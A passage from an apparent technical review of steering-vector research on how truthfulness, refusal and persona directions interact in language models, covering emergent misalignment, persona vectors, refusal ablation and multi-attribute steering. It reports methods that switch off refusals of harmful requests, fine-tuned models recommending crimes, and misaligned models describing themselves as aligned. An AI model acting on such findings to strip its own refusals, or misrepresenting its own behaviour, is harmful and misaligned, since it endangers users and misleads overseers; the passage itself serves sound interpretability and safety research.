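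One possible reason is that the unsteered model refuses most harmful requests by a wide margin. Steering could steadily shrink that margin without changing any replies, until many refusals fail at about the same steering strength. If so, the interference is already present at a strength of −2, and an engineer who only reads the replies would miss most of it.

The accuracy column is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the unsteered model scores 34.8% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, more than twice the 14.4% in this table, so the table must use a different or stricter test. If that test counts a refusal as a failure, a vector that only made the model more willing to answer would raise both accuracy and attack success.

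One of their examples fits this reading, because the model became more forthcoming without becoming more honest. Llama refuses a loaded question about race and crime, while the reply they label truthful gives crime rates for six groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably invented them.

### Attention heads with two effects

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect both false answers and refusals. They disabled one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell. The head's influence is the difference between the two falls:

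$$C = \text{fall in } \log P(\text{wrong}) - \text{fall in } \log P(\text{right})$$

For example, if disabling a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, then $C = 0.4$, and the head normally raises the log-probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The researchers also measured $C$ on harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply.

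Some heads favoured both false answers and refusals. Steering towards truth weakened these heads, which could explain why the model refused less. When the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the strongest overlap, attacks succeeded more often even without steering towards truth, so these heads seem to contribute to refusal.

It is less clear whether the overlap is larger than expected by chance. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if each list contained 100, about ten would appear on both at random. The choice of harmful requests also favours overlap, because Mahmoud and colleagues used 157 StrongReject requests that the model had answered when steered with the hallucination direction. Heads that affect both behaviours are likely to matter most on those requests.

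Sharing a head isn't the same as sharing a direction, because a head's output has many dimensions and can carry two signals along different ones. The repair that Mahmoud and colleagues propose depends on this. They trained a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs, then identified the features with the most influence on refusals and those with the most influence on wrong answers. They discarded the features on both lists and took the subspace $S$ spanned by the remaining refusal features. During fine-tuning, they removed the part of each gradient $g$ that lay in this subspace:

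$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

where $\Pi_S(g)$ is the projection of $g$ onto $S$. The model could then learn a new task with less effect on its refusal features.

They tested the method by training Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions mixed with 10% harmful requests and harmful replies. After ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank updates, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 55.2%. Protecting the refusal features lowered it to 4.0%, and average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and language fell only from 75.4% to 73.6%. Protecting randomly chosen features lowered the attack success rate only to 40.0%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right features.

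When the training data contained no harmful examples, the protected model scored 36.5% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, up from 34.8% before fine-tuning, and its attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 0.8% to 0.6%. So a model can become slightly more truthful without refusing fewer harmful requests. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the repair to the steering that had produced the trade-off, where the gain in accuracy was several times larger, so it is still unknown whether strong steering towards truth can leave refusals intact.

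### Changing refusals can lower truthfulness

Steering refusal also affects truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores, but that ablating their trained direction lowers them less than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The table lists each model's scores and the share of the drop avoided by using the trained direction.

| Model | No intervention | Difference in means | Trained direction | Loss avoided |
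|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

Ablating either direction had a broadly similar effect on refusals, so a weaker intervention can't easily explain the smaller losses. Part of the interference therefore comes from how the refusal direction was estimated, not from refusal itself. In Gemma 2 9B, that part is at least 3.9 of the 8.3 points, and it could be larger because the training penalised changes on ordinary instructions but did not target truthfulness. In Qwen 2.5 3B, though, using the trained direction hardly reduced the loss.

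TruthfulQA may exaggerate the remaining loss. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores but left other abilities mostly unchanged. In Llama 3 70B, TruthfulQA fell from 61.8 to 59.5, but accuracy fell only from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU's exam questions and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K's mathematics problems, so there was clearly no general loss of knowledge.

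Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A truthful answer to such a question often rejects a popular claim. If an intervention makes a model less inclined to say no, the model may accept the claim instead, even though it represents the facts as accurately as before. Comparing scores by category would help to test whether the sensitive topics explain the losses. They probably do if the losses are limited to those topics, but probably don't if the model also does worse on misconceptions about cooking or grammar.

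Refusing can also be the honest choice, as when the medical assistant has no information about a drug. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied this kind of refusal with 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147, and gave confident wrong answers, which Kazei calls *confabulations*, to 402. The model graded its own answers, but its grades agreed substantially with those of another model that could search the web.

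Kazei estimated a direction for declining with a probe, from a sparse autoencoder feature, and by optimising a vector directly. Each pair of directions was 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.16). Yet adding any of the three made most confabulations begin like refusals, often with "As", even when the added vector's norm was no larger than the activation's.

Only about a third of these replies went on to decline the question, and the rest answered it after all. Kazei then forced the model to start with the same opening without changing its activations, and again about a third of the replies became refusals. The vectors therefore seem to affect refusal mainly by changing the first word or two, after which the model continues from its own text.

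Steering in the opposite direction made the model less honest about what it didn't know, turning most of its refusals into confabulations, but left the originally correct answers intact. Something similar could happen on TruthfulQA if an intervention affects the model's tendency to reject claims more than it affects what the model knows. However, Kazei examined the three directions closely in only one small model, and other work found separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety.

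### A wider search for side effects

A study that tests only truthfulness and refusal can miss other changes. In *SteeringSafety* (formerly SteeringControl), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 17 datasets to look for side effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They applied five steering methods to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, then tested the steered models on everything the intervention wasn't meant to change, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

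They summarise each intervention with two numbers. Let $y_d$ be the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering, from 0 to 1, and $y_d'$ its score afterwards. For the target datasets $T$ and all other datasets $O$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If the target score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, steering has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25. If one of two other scores falls by 0.10 and the second rises by 0.02, entanglement is about 0.07.

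Because the changes are squared, improvements also count as entanglement. A medical assistant that became less sycophantic as a side effect would get a worse entanglement figure. One large change can also produce the same figure as many small ones. If one of ten scores falls by 0.30 and the others stay the same, entanglement is 0.095, the same as if all ten had changed by 0.095. The individual results are therefore more informative than the averages.

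The largest side effects were in social behaviours (sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations), where scores fell by up to 76%. Steering against refusals lowered scores for moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning barely changed, with an average entanglement below 2% in every case.

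Reducing refusals made models more sycophantic, so a change to harmlessness also affected honesty. This fits Buchan's suggestion that a vector against sycophancy may overlap with refusal directions. A general tendency to say no could contribute both to refusing dangerous requests and to disagreeing with users.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests. This result is similar to what Mahmoud and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, but it may not confirm their finding, because the intervention had a different aim. It targeted answers that contradict a supplied text, and in one of its three tests the text contradicts what the model has learned. If a leaflet gave the medical assistant the wrong maximum dose, the assistant would do well on this test by repeating it. A vector estimated from such data could make a model defer more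 to whatever is in its prompt, including harmful instructions.

Siu and colleagues report that interventions that reduced hallucination usually had few side effects. Removing refusals seriously worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama but had negligible effects on them in Qwen 2.5 7B. It is therefore risky to predict one model's side effects from another's, although the ranking of methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen.

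Two methods aimed at the same behaviour can also have different side effects. In Llama, steering with a difference in means and steering with a principal component both reduced claims that had no support in the prompt or the training data. But the principal component reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while the difference in means increased them. The choice of direction may not explain this difference, because the methods also used different prompt formats and changed activations at different tokens.

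Siu and colleagues left steering towards more refusals out of their benchmark because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. This obviously makes them less helpful, but the effect on honesty is harder to measure, since a model that declines every question makes no false statements.

### Truth before post-training, refusal after

Truthfulness and refusal seem to develop at different stages of training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the assistants post-trained from them. They computed the difference in mean activations between true and false statements (such as "The city of Seattle is in France"), and between harmful and harmless requests.

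In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the assistant had very similar truth directions, and a direction taken from either version worked as an intervention in the other. Their refusal directions were less alike: the assistant's worked in the base model, but the base model's had limited effect in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to keep the direction for plain factual truth while changing how the model represents refusal. Ying and colleagues found larger changes for sycophantic lying, so this stability may not extend to every kind of honesty.

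If truth and refusal were a single feature, post-training should have moved both directions or neither, but it moved only one. The two can still interfere with each other even if they have separate origins. Post-training could build refusals partly from attention heads that already affect which claims a model accepts, which would produce the overlap that Mahmoud and colleagues report. Du and colleagues compared each direction with its counterpart in another version of the model, so their results don't show how truth and refusal affect each other within one assistant.

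### Three explanations for the interference

When steering one objective changes another, the model may use shared components for both, the engineer may have estimated an imprecise direction, or the steering may be strong enough to cause general damage. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. An engineer can replace an imprecise direction or weaken steering that causes damage. If the objectives share components, the engineer may have to accept a trade-off or retrain the model.

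The best-supported explanation for part of these losses is that the steering directions are imprecise. Wollschläger and colleagues estimated the refusal direction differently and avoided about 40% of the TruthfulQA loss on average. The hallucination direction that Mahmoud and colleagues used could easily be imprecise too, since TruthfulQA covers sensitive topics and the direction might therefore partly reflect willingness to answer. Imprecision is a weaker explanation for the losses that remain after a better estimate, though a still better one might remove them.

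Strong steering probably affects other objectives partly by damaging the model in general. Some of the harmful replies that Mahmoud and colleagues print from their steered model begin with non-words such as "I'm't" and "I'm'd", as if steering had disrupted a familiar opening. When Siu and colleagues stopped filtering out settings that change ordinary replies too much, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering.

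Damage alone probably would not raise TruthfulQA accuracy, which kept increasing between −3 and −5 in the hallucination experiment. Reasoning scores also remained stable in the benchmark and after Arditi and colleagues' ablations. But this doesn't rule out damage to refusals, because a disturbance too small to affect arithmetic could still change the first words of a reply.

The evidence for shared components is more direct but less controlled. Suppressing the attention heads shared by truth and refusal weakened refusals, but those heads could still carry the two in different directions. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition, in which several concepts overlap in the same activations, might cause the side effects they measured. They present this only as a hypothesis, because they did not identify the overlapping features or show that steering had moved them.

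To distinguish the explanations, a researcher could compare the truth vector with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. If the random vectors weaken refusals about as much, the cause is probably general damage. The researcher could also estimate the truth direction from cleaner data, then adjust each vector's strength until all of them produce the same gain in truthfulness. Comparing vectors at equal strength would be misleading, because a vector that barely affects truthfulness will often have few side effects too. The explanations predict different results:

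| Explanation | Random vectors of the same length | Cleaner truth direction, same gain in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Refusals mostly hold | Refusals still weaken |
| Imprecise direction | Refusals mostly hold | Refusals mostly hold |
| General damage | Refusals weaken about as much | Refusals hold only if a smaller push is enough |

Du and colleagues' results suggest that a cleaner truth direction could be estimated in a base model. Post-training has not yet taught that model to refuse, so the direction is less likely to contain the assistant's tendency to refuse or comply. If steering the assistant with this direction makes it more truthful without affecting refusals, the original vector was probably imprecise. The data should consist of plain facts on subjects that no model would decline to discuss, and the test should count declined questions separately from false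 answers.

If refusals still weaken, the researcher may not have found the right direction. A stronger test would run the model on the same harmful requests with and without the truth vector and, in the steered run, reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its unsteered value at every later layer. The researcher would then apply the same reset on factual questions. If refusals return and the gain in truthfulness remains, the two objectives depend on components that an engineer can separate. If the reset restores refusals but removes the gain, and resetting a random direction does not remove it, the truth vector probably works through something that refusal also needs.

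## Character directions that move all three objectives

If a developer trains the medical assistant on examples with wrong doses, it will learn to give wrong doses, but it may also start recommending fraud to users who ask about money. One explanation is that the model represents what kind of character is speaking, and a character who gives dangerous medical advice would probably give criminal advice too.

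*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would partly be traits of that character, so a change of character could affect all three even if their own directions were at right angles. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

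### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

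That control suggests that the implied intent matters more than the code, as the character hypothesis predicts. But Nadaf could not reproduce the result in the replies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests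 became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't require undoing refusal training.

Their main score counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. It measures harmlessness more than honesty or helpfulness, so a high score alone can't show that all three have changed.

### One direction or several

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared direction behind the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes their method as taking a difference in means from a misaligned model's activations and using it to induce or reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this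 work covered only the Qwen 2.5 family.

Li, Dai and colleagues found similar agreement only when the training data had similar formats. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. They then rewrote the bad medical advice as computer functions and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.46, even though the content was the same. Changing the format of datasets also reduced misalignment by about half on average, so noisier estimates of the directions may account for part of the low cosine.

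The ablation results are less likely to be noise. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A single shared direction can't produce opposite effects like these. The insecure-code direction also had a large effect despite being nearly orthogonal to the medical one, but showing that this effect was specific would require ablating random directions for comparison.

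Models trained on harmful advice may share components as well as directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every copy, while random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

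They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. This test used only nine prompts, and all three directions came from the same response pairs, which the medical copy had written. The agreement may therefore be weaker for more varied data, such as insecure code.

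### Persona vectors and a subspace that precedes training

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*. According to Li, Dai and colleagues, Chen's team computed the difference between a model's activations under evil and kind system prompts, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly. Chen's team also studied sycophancy, so the method covers failures of both harmlessness and honesty.

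Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before bad training begins. He ran the same response through Qwen 2.5 14B twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so it caused the differences in activations. He extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code).

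The character subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008. Subspaces for formal versus casual style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80, so character isn't unique in being shared across subjects. But the shared character subspace overlapped only 0.18 with the shared style subspace, so the two were mostly distinct.

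Nadaf then removed the character subspace from the residual stream throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Removing the character subspace only after training eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, with nearly all replies still coherent.

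The removal experiment has a confound. The model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so there may have been no narrow behaviour left to generalise. The addition experiment avoids this problem and is better evidence that the subspace causes misalignment. Its result is less surprising given that the subspace came from a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, because we would expect a reckless speaker to give harmful answers on many subjects.

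### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from ordinary assistants instead of misaligned ones. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions. They averaged the activations on replies that expressed the role well enough, then computed

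$$v = \text{average as the default assistant} - \text{average across the roles}$$

This *assistant axis* was close to the main direction along which the roles differed, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 between the two at the middle layer of every model. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were near the assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard were near the other.

The axis affects harmlessness. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, and steering along the axis towards the assistant significantly lowered that rate. The steered models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so most of the improvement didn't come from refusals.

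Steering along this axis also affects some forms of honesty and helpfulness. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it identified itself as a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The claim is false, although a model told to play an economist may be acting rather than lying. In base models, steering towards the assistant produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and friendly people, so the axis is probably associated with helpful characters even before post-training.

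To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest allowed reading along the axis. If $\tau$ is 4, capping raises a reading of 1 to 4 and leaves a reading of 6 alone. Ordinary steering would shift both. Capping several layers reduced harmful responses in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Competence therefore seems to be largely separate from whatever this axis controls.

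A character's distance from the assistant only partly predicts how harmful it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles in Qwen, position on the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for only 15% to 27% of the variation.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The OpenAI study found several directions for bad characters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, then looked for features that became more active after the model was trained on wrong answers. They steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

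The strongest of the ten directions was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other directions related to sarcasm. The ten were more similar to each other than random features are, but not identical.

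The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not make answers less factually correct, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Different kinds of bad training also produced different patterns of misbehaviour, and no pattern matched the effect of any single feature. GPT-4o therefore seems to have several character directions that affect the objectives in different proportions, rather than a single direction from good to bad.

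This evidence comes from a laboratory's own deployed model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. Lu and colleagues, some of whom are researchers at Anthropic, used open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Neither study measures the angles between directions for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, or covers a frontier model of 2026. Such a model's different size and post-training may give it a different geometry.

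### How a persona can control refusal

A character direction can causally affect refusal even when it is only weakly aligned with the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that the cosine between a "compliant persona" direction and a refusal direction at layer 20 was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the persona direction lowered Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%.

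A single neuron could produce such an effect. Let $r$ be an activation's reading along the refusal direction and $p$ its reading along the persona direction, and suppose that the directions are exactly orthogonal. A neuron in a later layer computes

$$\max(0,\ r - 10p)$$

and its output makes "I can't" more likely. With $r = 5$ and $p = 0$ the output is 5, and the model refuses. If an engineer raises $p$ to 2, the refusal reading is still 5, but the neuron's output is 0. Raising $r$ to 10 before this layer doesn't help, since $10 - 20$ is still negative. Adding refusal after this layer does help, and so does removing $p$ before it.

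Zhong and Li's experiments mostly fit this pattern. With the persona vector added at layer 20, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 restored refusals to only 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 restored them to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 restored them to 65.5%. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret because one safety classifier flagged 98.1% of the replies as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them. Adding the direction that early may therefore have disrupted the replies without making the model give useful harmful answers.

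The stronger evidence comes from ablating the persona direction in later layers:

| Layer of the ablation, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |
| 22, random direction | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the result at layer 20, but it was almost guaranteed, because the ablation removes the persona vector immediately after the experiment adds it. Ablation at layer 18 was also expected to fail, since that layer comes before the addition. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removing the persona component at layer 22 restored most refusals, so much of the suppression must happen after that layer. Removing it at layer 24 reversed only about half of the suppression. These results support the order in the title, at least for this intervention.

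Some of the effect may still come from direct overlap. Zhong and Li argue that a cosine of −0.18 is too far from −1 for the persona vector simply to cancel refusal, but the size of the push also matters. At that cosine, a push of 15 units along the persona vector lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 2.7, which could matter if refusal depends on a small margin.

The word "persona" may also be too broad. The prompts used to create the vector contrast a speaker who gives complete answers with one who always deflects or refuses, so the vector resembles the compliance vector in *Steering Externalities* more than a general character. The steering was strong enough to make many replies useless. Only 42.2% of Llama's replies complied with the harmful request, while 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful answers and were typically incoherent or off-topic. The experiment shows that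 one direction can block refusal in later layers, but not that a model's overall character normally determines whether it refuses.

### What a model does and how it describes itself

If one character controlled all of a model's behavior, a model that behaves harmfully should also describe itself as harmful, unless the character is a liar. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fit it better. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 sensitive questions.

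| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

Self-descriptions matched behaviour in the financial, sports and medical models, and the model trained on financial advice identified 99% of its most harmful answers as its own. The two did not match in the other three models, and the one trained on insecure code identified only 14%. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. Harmful behaviour and an accurate description of it can therefore change separately, although a false description is not necessarily a lie if the model has no access to the relevant facts about itself.

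Weckauff and colleagues then compared two directions, each computed as a difference in mean activations. The first was the difference between harmful and harmless answers. The second was the difference between replies in which a model rated itself as misaligned and replies in which it rated itself as aligned, pooled across six scales (harmful, evil, misaligned, unhelpful, dishonest and feared, each against its opposite). The cosine between the two directions was close to 0 in every model, and probes for one property did not reliably predict the other.

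They suggest that the near-orthogonality explains why some models misdescribe themselves. But the directions were just as close to orthogonal in the three models whose behaviour and self-description agreed, so the angle can't explain the difference between the groups. The directions might be nearly orthogonal only because the tasks require different kinds of text, with ratings and choices for self-assessment and answers to open questions for the harmfulness test. Pooling the scales also hides any difference between how a model represents itself as helpful, harmless or honest.

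### Testing for a common cause

If two directions overlap, pushing activations along either one also changes the reading along the other. If character is instead a common cause of changes in all three objectives, changing it should change refusals, but changing refusals directly should not change the character or the other objectives.

| Experiment | Common cause | Overlap alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change the character direction | All three objectives change, even if their directions are orthogonal to it | Each objective changes according to its overlap with that direction |
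| Change only the refusal direction | Character and honesty stay the same | Overlapping directions also change |
| Hold character fixed during bad training | The objectives stop changing together | The objectives still change together |

Zhong and Li found that a weakly aligned direction had a large effect, as the common-cause account predicts for the first experiment, but they measured only refusal. The GPT-4o results fit that account less well, because the toxic persona feature did not make answers less factually correct. Several character directions with different effects would fit the results better than one cause for all three objectives.

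Evidence on the second prediction is mixed too. Siu and colleagues found that reducing refusals makes models more sycophantic, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores. A common cause acting alone would not produce these effects. It could still explain them if the refusal directions were imprecise and contained some of the character direction. Measuring the character reading before and after the ablation would test this.

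Nadaf's removal experiment and Lu and colleagues' capping come closest to holding character fixed. Both reduced harmful behaviour, which is good evidence that character affects harmlessness. Neither measured honesty separately, so they are weaker evidence that character links harmlessness to honesty. Applying capping while repeating Mahmoud and colleagues' steering towards truth would test that link directly. If refusals recovered and the gain in accuracy remained, a shift in character probably caused the original trade-off.

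A change of character also doesn't fully explain which prompts get misaligned answers after training. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the bad training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the misaligned models' answers tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt was from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activations on a prompt before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

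If training simply replaced the assistant with an evil character, distance shouldn't matter so much. When Li, Dai and colleagues instead told four original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it varied widely between models. In Olmo it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after bad training, so this comparison doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

Character directions may still be useful as a warning. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers contained insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, before the main test detected any misalignment. A developer who saw this change in the medical assistant would have reason to inspect its training data. They would still have to test the doses it recommends, its refusals and its answers to harmless questions separately.

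## Steering several objectives at once with orthogonal vectors

A developer might want the medical assistant to state doses more accurately, refuse fewer harmless questions and still withhold lethal doses. Extracting a steering vector for each aim and adding them all can fail. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots found this approach "largely unsuccessful" in 2024, and describes the same failure in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the vector for one personality trait raised that trait's average rating, as judged by a language model, from 1.29 to 2.89 out of 10. Adding vectors for two traits at once raised the average rating of the targeted traits only from 1.66 to 1.69.

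### Why sums of vectors fail

Suppose that harmlessness has the direction $a = (1, 0)$ and honesty has the direction $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6. If the extracted harmlessness vector happens to be three times as long as the honesty vector, the sum is

$$3a + b = (2.4,\ 0.8)$$

The harmlessness reading rises by 2.4, but the honesty reading changes by $-0.6 \times 2.4 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = -0.8$, so the assistant becomes less honest even though the engineer meant to make it more honest.

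Giving both vectors a length of 1 stops the longer one from dominating, but they still partly cancel. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), which raises each reading by only 0.4. To raise each by 1, the engineer has to multiply the sum by 2.5, which gives a vector (1, 2) of length 2.24. If the directions were at right angles, a vector of length 1.41 would be enough.

The extra length matters because large steering vectors damage the text. When Ghasemi's team doubled the strength of the summed vectors for pairs of traits in Qwen, average coherence fell from 90.1 to 45.8 out of 100, and doubling the strength again lowered it to 6.0.

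Real steering vectors vary in length and are not always orthogonal. In Llama 3.2 3B, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. Directions for conversational tone had cosines as low as −0.45 (concise and expert) and as high as 0.46 (casual and empathetic). Positive overlap is also a problem, because each vector adds to the other's effect and the engineer steers too far.

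All of this has an exact solution at a single layer, because an engineer can compute the matrix $P$ of pushing vectors from the reading vectors, and $P$ gives the push (1, 2) directly. A method that trains its vectors therefore has to provide more than separate readings at one layer. Most of the methods below are designed to do so by adjusting how strongly each token is pushed.

### Orthogonal vectors with a gate for each token

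Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train a steering vector $\theta_t$ for each attribute $t$, along with a *gate* that sets how strongly the vector acts on each token. Their method, MAT-STEER, changes an activation $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t \cdot h + c_t)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the honesty gate is 0.9 at the name of a drug and 0.02 at the word "the", the honesty vector acts almost entirely on the drug's name.

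Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{good}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{bad}} + \lambda_3 \sum_{t \neq t'} \cos^2(\theta_t, \theta_{t'})$$

The first term compares the steered activations of bad examples with the unsteered activations of good ones, and covers their spread as well as their average. The second and third terms penalise open gates on good and bad examples respectively. These penalties push the gates towards 0, so a gate opens only where the better match outweighs them. The last term is 0 when the steering vectors are orthogonal. After adding the vectors, MAT-STEER rescales the activation to its original length.

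Even when the steering vectors are orthogonal, the honesty gate's value can depend on an activation's component along the harmlessness vector. The gate is computed with its own vector, $w_{\text{honesty}}$, and the loss doesn't make the harmlessness vector orthogonal to $w_{\text{honesty}}$.

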